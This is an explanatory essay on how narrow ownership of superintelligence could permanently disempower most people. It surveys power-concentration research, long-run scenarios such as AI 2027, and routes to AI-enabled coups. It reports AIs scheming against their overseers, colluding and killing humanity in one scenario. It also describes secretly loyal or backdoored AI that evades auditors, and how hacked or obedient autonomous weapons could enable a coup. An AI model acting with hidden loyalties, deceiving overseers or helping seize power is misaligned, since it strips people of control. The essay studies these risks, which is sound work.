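# If superintelligent AI serves only a few owners: would most people lose power for good?

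## What would it mean for people to be disempowered by AI that serves a few?

If AI comes to do most of the work that people do today, whoever directs the AI will direct most of what gets done. Researchers use the term "extreme power concentration" for a possible future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. The concern arises even if every AI system does just what its owners want.

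Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, sketched such a future for the United States in an interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems run by big technology companies, and those systems favour candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the most generous offer wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes.

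Power is already unequal. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, and three men whose combined wealth exceeds $1 trillion. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, even the richest country earns at most a quarter of the world's income, and every company earns less than 1% of it. Hadshar worries about a future in which power is far more concentrated than it is today.

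### Some terms

Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. US federal agencies are now supposed to say "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still say AI, and that superintelligence typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

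Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human worker. AGI would be enough to make workers dispensable. Superintelligence would also let its owner plan and invent better than everyone else.

Making workers dispensable matters politically because large projects have always needed many willing people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. That many people need some persuading that the project is acceptable, and they can quit or refuse if it isn't. With an obedient AI workforce, a project's leaders would not need to persuade them.

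A narrow owner is the person or small group whose instructions the most capable AI systems follow, whether or not they legally own those systems. In a scenario that Hadshar invented, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, where a company called Apex AI has three of nine seats. The council is formally in charge, but its AI advisers all run on Apex's technology and quietly further Apex's interests. Within a few years, most major decisions go the way that the executives of Apex and one other company want, which makes those executives the narrow owners.

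A dominant power is a state, company, coalition or AI that no rival can challenge. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy. A narrow owner need not be dominant, since several companies could each answer to a few people and still hold one another in check. A world government that answered to every voter would fit Bostrom's definition without being narrow.

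### Whom does the AI serve?

Operator alignment means that an AI reliably does what those in charge of it intend. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment and describe three ways it can fail. The operator may not know what she wants, she may convey it badly, or the system may turn a well-stated goal into the wrong actions. They contrast direct alignment with social alignment, where the system's goals fit those of society as a whole, counting everyone the system affects.

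Two of their examples show the gap. Ted builds software to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data because he wants unbiased decisions. The software infers race from names, addresses and schools, so its choices are still biased. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out.

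Better engineering would help Ted but would do nothing about Mark, who already has the system he wants. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat social alignment as a problem of governance, which requires enforcing existing norms on the people who build and run AI and writing new ones that bind the systems directly. Telling the AI to "serve society" instead would not easily solve the problem, because they consider perfect social alignment unattainable. In practice, a society can rank some outcomes above others but has to leave many pairs unranked.

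If a head of state who wants to cancel the next election took Mark's place, and a superintelligence replaced the recommendation system, perfect operator alignment would make that ruler more dangerous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the underlying conflict as a trade-off between one party's control and another's. Voters constrain a government because they can remove it. A government can also constrain voters, for instance by restricting speech, and AI may give more help to those already in power. So knowing that an AI is under control settles little unless we also know who controls it.

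### Power to act and power over others

People might lose power without becoming poorer. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, above all to build a good life. "Power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't.

One person can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, and the patients can do more too. Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, is different because whenever somebody holds it, somebody else is subject to it. He exempts cases like the honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and the positions with the team's consent and for the team's good.

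An economy in which AI does the work could therefore give everyone better medicine, more goods and more free time while the AI's owners gained the ability to direct everyone else. Rising living standards would be poor evidence that people had kept their power. Bales discusses the view that the ability to control people counts as domination even if nobody uses it, so that a kind owner who left everyone alone would still dominate them. Bales takes no position on this view and focuses on power that someone uses.

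He also sees limits to the argument. He is writing about AI systems that take power for themselves, but much of his reasoning also applies to human owners. A strong party wants power over a weaker one mainly because it needs the other's labour or fears the other's resistance. If its machines can do everything and it fears nobody, both reasons fade. Even a party that needs something from people may do better to trade than to use force, since force invites retaliation. An owner of superintelligence might therefore have little motive to run other people's lives.

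That is some comfort about daily oppression, but less about resources. Power to act can also harm others when it uses up something in limited supply, such as land. An owner with boundless ambitions might leave little for anyone else without ever giving them an order.

### Income, voice and the far future

People could lose at least three things, and each loss could happen without the others. They could lose their income, because nobody would pay them for work that AI does more cheaply. They could lose their political voice, meaning their share in their society's decisions. Or they could lose influence over how civilisation develops in the centuries after them and what it does with resources beyond Earth.

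If wages collapsed but elections still decided who governs, voters could give themselves a share of what the AI produces. In Hadshar's American scenario, incomes rise but the vote stops mattering. She thinks such a future would be much less good than it could have been, even if an enlightened welfare state kept everyone comfortable, because nobody would have deliberated properly about how to run it.

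The far future is the hardest of the three to picture, and Bales describes a case that isolates it. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People are comfortable and govern themselves, but they have no say in nearly all of what happens from then on. If a few human owners took the place of the AI systems, almost everyone would be in the same position. Hadshar mentions one way this might happen: the leader in AI reaches space first and claims what is there, though she isn't sure that being first would give a lasting advantage.

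Bales concedes that some would deny that the galaxy case is disempowerment, since people on Earth could still live well and govern themselves. He suspects the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks the arrangement is, and he leaves the question somewhat open. People who care mainly about their own lives and their children's will probably find the arrangement easy to accept, unlike those who think most of what matters lies in the future.

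Human disempowerment means that most or all people permanently lose any real say over the decisions that shape their future. Falling income alone does not qualify. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that permanent disempowerment could coexist with survival and material prosperity. Stead and Hobbs also require permanence in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Under their definition, AI must give a small group great power, and the group must use it to disempower a majority in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A company that took a huge lead and lost it to competitors five years later would not meet this definition.

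*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" in a milder sense. It looks for single conversations with chatbots that have distorted a user's view of reality or led the user to judgements and actions that aren't authentically their own. That could matter for politics if it happened to enough people, but someone can recover from a bad conversation.

### A few people in charge, or none

In an AI takeover, AI systems take power for their own ends, against the will of the people who built them, and the owners lose power along with everyone else. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" only for this wider loss, in which humans as a species no longer shape civilisation. A world under one human dictator would not meet his definition, because a human would still be making the decisions, though the difference may be slight for the other eight billion people.

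In an AI-enabled coup, the human counterpart to an AI takeover, a small group uses AI to seize power over a state illegitimately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that this could happen even in established democracies, because leaders could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation they now need. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, has reduced both dangers to the same three steps, and the only difference is whom the AI works for.

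| AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|
| People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Anyone who believes that superhuman AI could overpower a state on its own initiative already accepts most of what a coup using AI would require. They could still dispute whether the AI would obey anyone, and whom it would obey.

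### The argument as a chain

A coup is only one way for a few people to end up ruling. Great wealth might get them there too, or a public too confused to resist. The general argument that narrow ownership of superintelligence would cost most people their power for good, and that they would be worse off for it, runs through five claims:

1. AI replaces human work, including the work of soldiers and officials, so that people lose the leverage that comes from being needed.
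2. A few people control the AI.
3. They use it to rule, openly or from behind institutions that still look familiar.
4. Their rule lasts, because they can achieve lock-in, which makes the future far less open than it was before.
5. The result is bad for everyone else.

The argument depends on all five claims, so a critic has to refute only one. Hadshar lists several ways the claims could fail. AI abilities could level off. Rapid progress from AI that improves AI might fizzle out, letting laggards catch up so that no developer keeps a large lead. Existing institutions might spread the gains and restrain the owners, or the owners might turn out to be generous. Even if each claim is likely, all five together may not be. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

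Some steps in the argument are harder to refute than they look, though. Proof that plumbers and nurses will keep their jobs would not rule out a coup if the army no longer needed soldiers. Showing only that the owners would be generous would answer the claim that the result is bad, but everyone else would still lack power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in this type of argument needs its own evidence, and that blocking one route lowers the risk from that route but may leave others open.

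The most important of the other routes starts when the owners lose control of their systems. That could happen suddenly, in a takeover, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraint, as Giella reports. In *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2025) summarizes a similar argument, known as Control Inversion, as the claim that AI will "ultimately absorb power from humans rather than grant us power". Their worry is notable because both work at companies that build such systems. But these are statements of opinion, and Wang allows that constraints might work.

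If the AI escaped its owners' control, a few people would no longer control it, but everyone else would not regain their say. The more someone trusts engineers to solve operator alignment, the less reason they have to worry about AI escaping its owners, and the more reason they have to worry about what the owners will ask it to do.

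## What long-run futures have researchers described?

Published accounts of the long run differ mainly on who controls the most capable AI and what everyone else keeps. Control might rest with one person or a small group, several rivals, the public, the AI itself or no one. Everyone else might keep a political voice, an income, both or neither. Some accounts are forecasts, some are stories meant to illustrate a danger, and some are arguments only that a future is possible.

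### One power or many

Bostrom describes a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thinks a singleton could prevent wars and arms races, which rival powers find hard to stop even when stopping would benefit them all. But if it rules badly, no other power remains to correct it. He also hypothesized that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, for better or worse.

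In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom contrasts this with a multipolar world, where several powers still compete after AI has overtaken people. Nobody could dictate to everyone else, but competition could be very hard on people who live by working. Anyone with enough computers could copy a digital worker, and the copies would push wages down towards the cost of running one more of them, which may be far less than a person needs to live. People who owned shares or land could still do well. The multipolar world might not last, since one power could pull ahead later or the rivals could merge by treaty.

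In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, set out four possible worlds for 2035 along similar lines. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, describe the two axes that combine to form them. The first is how many actors can build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day. In CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for the project's expert survey, this ranges from two or three actors to dozens. The second axis is governance, which ranges from all major countries following common rules with some means of enforcement to each running its own competing framework.

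Brandt and Segal explain in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the number of AI builders depends largely on cost. If better AI keeps requiring more data and computing power, only a few actors will be able to afford to build it. New algorithms or chips could make it cheap enough for many. The surveyed experts split on this point, though most expect fragmented governance.

CFR offers the four worlds as plausible futures for governments and businesses to use in planning. None is a singleton, since even the most concentrated has two or three builders. The axes measure only what happens among states and companies, so a citizen in any of the four worlds might have both a vote and a wage, or neither.

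### A few people with obedient AI

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes each. The one closest to narrow ownership is the "enslaved god", in which people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce extraordinary technology and wealth. Whether this turns out well depends on the people in control. Tegmark also asks whether confining the superintelligence would be wrong if it were conscious.

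Even well-meaning controllers would have to design a government that stays good for a very long time, which Tegmark thinks is hard. A single leader can act quickly, but power corrupts and successions are risky. A larger group has to guard against members who conspire to take over. If the group's goals drift too much, a good society can turn terrible, but if they never change, the group may fail to adapt. Tegmark presents these futures as possibilities and asks readers which they would want.

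*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story of this kind month by month. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

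In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The researchers confirm their suspicions, shut Agent-4 down and build safer successors, starting with a model whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five rival American projects and move most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

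Some committee members daydream about taking over the world, but none of them tries, partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. They agree that any change to the AI's goals needs the whole committee's approval. They also agree that every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to plot in secret. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties the same access to AI advice. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he alludes to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress in control, but the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election.

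Life then gets much better for most people. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, and a basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Investors become trillionaires but still rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". The AI Futures Project doesn't think this can last. Sooner or later the public will realise how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the committee will have to give up that power or subvert democracy. If it subverted democracy, it could probably keep power indefinitely.

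The paper describes both outcomes as plausible. Members who prefer shared power could go to Congress or the press, and a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against Congress. But some members might be ambitious, or afraid of what investigators with superintelligent help would find in their pasts, and the AI might offer them a nonviolent plan for taking power with little risk. The paper suggests that the real struggle would probably be over by 2030, though outsiders might not know who had won. Everyone else's political future would then depend on the loyalties of ten to twenty people.

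This ending is the authors' best guess at how humans could stay in control from such a bad starting point, and they admit it makes optimistic technical assumptions. They aimed for "predictive accuracy" in both endings and recommend neither. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hope its events don't happen.

The group also imagined a version with a single ruler in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025). The AI is secretly loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive, who ends up controlling a figurehead president. Other people enjoy peace, prosperity and new medicine. The group assumes that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry head, and warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could turn to repression or even genocide. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak sketch a harsher world, "AI-Dystopia", in which AI destroys massive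 numbers of jobs while a tiny elite grows rich, and oppressors no longer depend on people who might refuse their orders.

In Hadshar's Apex AI story, a few executives come to rule without a coup. The story begins in 2029, when Apex's AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and only people with connections to the council or the big AI companies can use the best systems. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox AI, which would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. The proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest, but most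 of those advisers are also Apex or Paradox models.

In one scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. The executives could take over the council at any time but don't need to, because it already decides as they wish. No one takes power on a particular day, so courts and armies have no obvious moment to step in.

Hadshar calls the scenario "very stylised" and offers it only as an illustration. It depends on AI systems whose bias is too subtle for weaker models to detect, and on two companies whose systems filter almost everything that people read and hear. A third company or a foreign government with AI good enough to expose the bias could disrupt the arrangement.

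### The AI in charge

In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. It divides the world into sectors with different ways of life, such as ones devoted to art, religion or pleasure. People can move between sectors but can't change the system. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some people alive as curiosities, much as humans keep pandas. It meets their basic needs, but they are miserable. People are powerless in both scenarios, and how well they live depends on how much the AI cares about their happiness.

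Tegmark has four more futures in which AI ends up in charge of some or all of what happens:

- A "protector god" looks after people while hiding so well that many doubt it exists.
- A "gatekeeper" prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as possible.
- "Conquerors" get rid of humanity.
- "Descendants" replace it gently, so that the last people regard the AIs as worthy heirs.

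Aaronson and Barak's "Singularia" resembles the happier of these worlds, with AIs that act like benevolent gods and provide unlimited abundance.

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* looks like one of the happy worlds for a while. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own ends. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It and its Chinese counterpart then persuade their governments to replace them both with a shared system, Consensus-1. They say it will benefit both countries, but it embodies a deal between the two AIs. People collect a luxurious basic income, and leaders and managers keep up the appearance of doing their old jobs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds that people are in its way and kills them all, keeping only genomes and brain scans.

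In a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo described this ending as one in which humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, so their owners never really control them. Yet in 2028 ordinary life looks nearly the same as in the slowdown ending. In both, people lose their jobs and hardly mind, governments become generous, and new medicines arrive every week. People living through that year could not tell from their own comfort which future they were heading for.

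*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that if AI development stays on its current path and soon produces AGI, AI will probably let humanity survive in comfort but leave it permanently in control of only a tiny part of the universe's resources.

The essay argues that farm animals suffer because farmers want something from them, whereas a superintelligence would want nothing from people and so would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions. Looking after people would use almost none of its resources, so it would need only a little goodwill, which it might pick up from training on human writing. The essay compares this to how humans would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it were safe and took few resources. People would still lose out, because the AIs would take nearly all of the about 4 billion galaxies that the essay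 counts as within reach. People could never grow to match the most powerful AIs, and in the very distant future their small share would limit how long humanity could last.

Readers disputed this in the comments. One called the balance fragile, because slightly less goodwill would mean extinction and slightly more would mean a real share of power. Another worried that an AI in a hurry would use up the Earth before it protected anyone. A third said that leaving enough sunlight for Earth would take about as small a share of the AI's wealth as a few dollars take of a billionaire's, but that billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who could use them. The essay's author replied that philanthropists can't afford to solve every problem of that kind, whereas preserving humanity is a single, conspicuous problem that would take few resources to solve.

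The objection that this future is fragile looks the most serious, because people would live comfortably without power only if the AI cared about them a little but not much. But the fewer resources it takes to keep people alive, the less the AI has to care, and the essay is most convincing when it argues that few are needed.

### Shared control, or no superintelligence

Fewer authors have described futures in which the public is in control. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* could lead there if the committee handed control to Congress, and Congress then handed it to voters. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the same team, the AI Futures Project, recommends a more deliberate route, which the authors consider plausible enough to aim for. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040; it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. According to Axios' *First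 look* (2026), the authors want the extra time partly to prevent AI power from concentrating in a few countries and companies.

Introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade spent making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the changes reversible. In this scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Even in this recommended future, most people have lost the leverage that comes from being needed at work.

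In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia," humans and superintelligences live side by side, with property rights to keep the peace. In his four remaining futures, no one builds superintelligence. People in the "egalitarian utopia" have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income, so they have little incentive to build it. In "1984," a human-run surveillance state bans the research. In "reversion," society gives up advanced technology, and in "self-destruction," humanity wipes itself out before building superintelligence.

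### Does it matter who is in charge at the start?

Most of these stories cover a few years or decades, and their importance for the far future depends on whether early winners can stay in place. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) opens with five claims about what might happen to intelligent life over millions of years or more:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Life will spread through space and evolve towards whatever reproduces best.
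- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- **D.** The future will always be open, so that nobody can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years.
- **E.** Societies can make many of their features last for millions or trillions of years, and early events determine which features those are.

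Under claims A to C, a committee like the one in *AI 2027* could do great harm to people alive at the time, but the far future would be much the same without it. Under claim D, the committee's successors could always change course. The identity of the first controllers would matter forever only under claim E. The paper defends E by arguing that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible. It does not claim that anyone is likely to build them, and it allows that there could still be a strong case for A, B or C.

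### The scenarios side by side

The table sorts these futures by who controls the most capable AI and what everyone else keeps. "Income" means enough to live on, from any source.

| Who controls the AI | Voice and income | Income, no real voice | Neither | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group | – | *AI 2027* slowdown, if the committee keeps power; the CEO story; Apex AI | AI-Dystopia | Enslaved god |
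| Several rivals | Libertarian utopia (on people's own land) | – | Multipolar world, for people without capital | CFR's four worlds |
| The public | *AI 2027* slowdown, if the committee gives way; *AI 2040* | – | – | – |
| The AI itself | Gatekeeper | Benevolent dictator; protector god; zookeeper; Singularia; *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | Conquerors; descendants; *AI 2027* race | – |
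| No one | Egalitarian utopia; reversion | – | Self-destruction; claim A | 1984 (no voice, income unclear) |
| Could be any of these | – | – | – | Singleton; claims B to E |

A few placements are debatable. Hadshar doesn't say how much of the tripled economy reaches ordinary Americans, so Apex AI might belong one column to the right. People under a protector god feel they run their own lives, and some readers would count that as having a voice.

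When a few people rule in these stories, they usually let everyone else live well. AI-Dystopia is the exception, and it is only a brief sketch. The AI Futures Project mentions repression and genocide in its notes to the CEO story, but the story itself is gentler. This pattern may reflect a belief that superintelligence would let owners be generous while giving up little. It is weak evidence about how real owners would behave, because the writers decided how their characters would act.

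Researchers have also paid little attention to futures in which several narrow owners keep one another in check. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts with competition, since two companies trail OpenBrain by only a month. But in none of the table's long-run stories do several owners each command an obedient superintelligence for decades. Such owners might compete for public support, which would give people some leverage, or they might divide the world among themselves.

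None of these scenarios includes people who have a political voice but no income. That omission may be reasonable for a rich country, where voters with real power would probably vote themselves a share of what the AI produces. It is less reasonable for a democracy with no AI company to tax. Most of the scenarios take place in the United States. Other economies stagnate in the Apex story, and in *AI 2027* Africa and South America lose influence until foreign aid arrives. Citizens of such countries could keep their votes and still depend on what a foreign owner chose to send them.

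## How could a small group use AI to take power?

Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay or leak an order, and workers can strike. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would let a few people seize power without that help.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but attempts were rare in mature democracies. One explanation is that soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Research on coups suggests that this expectation matters a great deal.

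### Why officers back the likely winner

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He considers a coup a coordination game, where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than a small battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of violent election that the more popular side wins. An officer who picks the losing side may face a firing squad, and few officers want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

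An officer's own politics may have little effect on whether he backs a coup, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he prefers the government, so being on the winning side is worth 2 to him if the government survives and 1 if the coup succeeds. Being on the losing side is worth −10 either way. If he thinks the coup has probability p of succeeding, backing it is worth p − 10(1 − p) and backing the government is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p. Backing the coup becomes the better choice once p passes 12/23, or about 52%. If he preferred the coup by the same margin, the threshold would be about 48%.

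Coup plotters rush to the broadcasting station to announce that they have already won, because a minority can succeed if the majority never learns that it is a majority. In Moscow in 1991, this tactic worked against the plotters. According to Singh's analysis, recounted in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), the plotters had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the army and the public that the plotters had no backing. The plotters began to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off their attack on parliament.

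The historian Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Japanese rebels in 1936 seemed to be gaining support until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdogan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points out that one of these, a 1967 attempt, ended when mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than coordination.

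Whichever account is right, these coups failed or succeeded because of what people decided. An autonomous weapon has no career or comrades to protect, so its behaviour in a crisis depends on how its developers trained it and whose orders it accepts. That could make coups harder, since machines that reliably refused unlawful orders would not change sides because a general sounded confident on the radio. But if the machines obeyed one person, that person would not need to win over any officers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that 10% of the forces could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

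### Three ways to do without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. No system was close to that level when Forethought published the paper in April 2025. The paper estimates that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of such systems by 2030 if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. It describes three ways such AI would make coups easier.

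**Open loyalty to a leader.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys him. This would require AI that can do their jobs and is aligned well enough to follow his orders. Heads of state and senior commanders are best placed to arrange this because soldiers and officials are already expected to obey them. In one hypothetical example, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order.

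A president might not need to hide a plan for an army that answers only to the president. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. Existing drones don't check whether an order is legal, so a president could present the army's obedience as normal practice.

**Secret loyalty.** Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines an AI as secretly loyal if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. An AI with a narrow secret loyalty might perform one fixed action in response to one trigger, while an AI with a broad one would judge for itself when and how to help. The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* treats the broader kinds as the most worrying.

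The head of a leading AI company is best placed to make AI systems secretly loyal to himself, though a senior employee, an official or a foreign spy might also try. Today an executive would need help from engineers, who might expose the plan. Once AI did the engineering, he could tell one generation of systems to make the next one loyal to him. Each generation could pass on that loyalty until the company's models were designing weapons for the army. Auditors would also have to miss the loyalty, which is more likely if the company's AI is much better than theirs.

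Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into models whose weights anyone can download. Auditors who can only question the model and read its answers don't detect these loyalties. The paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Neither example is close to an AI that could wait for years and then help to overthrow a government. Kwon and colleagues think defence is feasible, partly because a secret loyalty has to serve someone in particular, which gives investigators something to look for.

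Davidson adds that if anyone keeps a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose the plotter. An army would also run on hundreds of specialised systems, and he thinks it might be impossible to secretly control them all. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, said that an executive who can train an AI to conceal its aims has reason to wonder whether it is concealing some from him. Davidson replied that companies will probably deploy their systems widely despite such doubts, but he agreed that the doubts might make a plotter hesitate.

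**Exclusive access.** A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Company executives would have this access by default, but a head of state would have to intervene in the company's work to get it. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models grow more dangerous, even employees may lose access to some abilities while the chief executive keeps it. AI may also replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. The size of the group's advantage would depend on whether one developer could pull far ahead of the others.

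Each of these makes the others easier. A head of state with the best AI could ask it how to get loyal weapons past the legislature, and an executive could use it to hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools could find.

### From advantage to coup

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and a fifth group of routes that would work without it.

| Path | How the plotters prevail | Must the army already use autonomous weapons? | Who is best placed |
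|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Weapons openly obey one leader | Yes | Head of state or senior officers |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons obey someone outside the chain of command | Yes | Head of an AI company |
| Hacking | Plotters disable some weapons and take over others | Yes | Whoever has much better cyber abilities than the defenders |
| Secret build-up | Plotters make weapons of their own | No | Head of an AI company, head of state or senior officers |
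| Conventional coup or backsliding | AI helps with strategy, persuasion and surveillance | No | Head of state or senior officers |

If AI from a single project designed most of an army's weapons, they might all share the same flaws, which would make hacking the whole army more plausible than it sounds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyberattack on an automated force may give the attacker control of its weapons, not just disable them. The secret build-up is the most speculative path. It requires AI that can do years of weapons research in months, and factories that can produce the weapons before anyone intervenes.

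The conventional routes need the least new technology. In democratic backsliding, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce obscure laws against his opponents. He could also replace the officials who might refuse or expose his orders, including those who run elections.

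Military plotters could use AI much as earlier plotters used the radio. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that a coup had broad support and had already succeeded. Singh's theory suggests that many officers would then go along with the coup, even if almost none of them wanted it.

### From one country to the world

Seizing a single government, even the American one, would leave a group far from controlling everything. Hadshar notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a coup might be only one step towards extreme power concentration. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the remaining steps could follow if rapid AI progress had already given one country an overwhelming lead. Whoever seized that country, most likely the United States or perhaps China, would also gain its lead.

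The lead might be military or economic. Hadshar calls the economic version "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company grows so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with more than 99% of all resources. A country that starts with a quarter of the world's output produces a third as much as all the others combined. To reach 99%, it would have to grow about 297-fold relative to them, or just over eight doublings. That would take about eight years if its economy doubled every year while the others stood still, and almost two centuries if it outgrew them by 3% a year.

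So this route requires a huge gap in growth to last for years without any rival copying the technology, stealing it or going to war over it. Hadshar thinks this is possible only if someone with privileged access to the best AI makes a concerted effort.

### Influence without a coup

A small group could also gain power without breaking any law. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expects messier routes like this to matter a lot, especially when combined with power grabs.

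One way is through wealth. A billionaire who wants more done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and large organisations eventually stop benefiting from extra staff. AI would remove most of these limits. With enough chips, the billionaire could run more copies of an AI worker that can do almost anything. Money would then produce results much faster, and those results could bring in more money and influence. For example, a company might study every member of Congress closely and offer each one campaign money and superhuman AI help with re-election.

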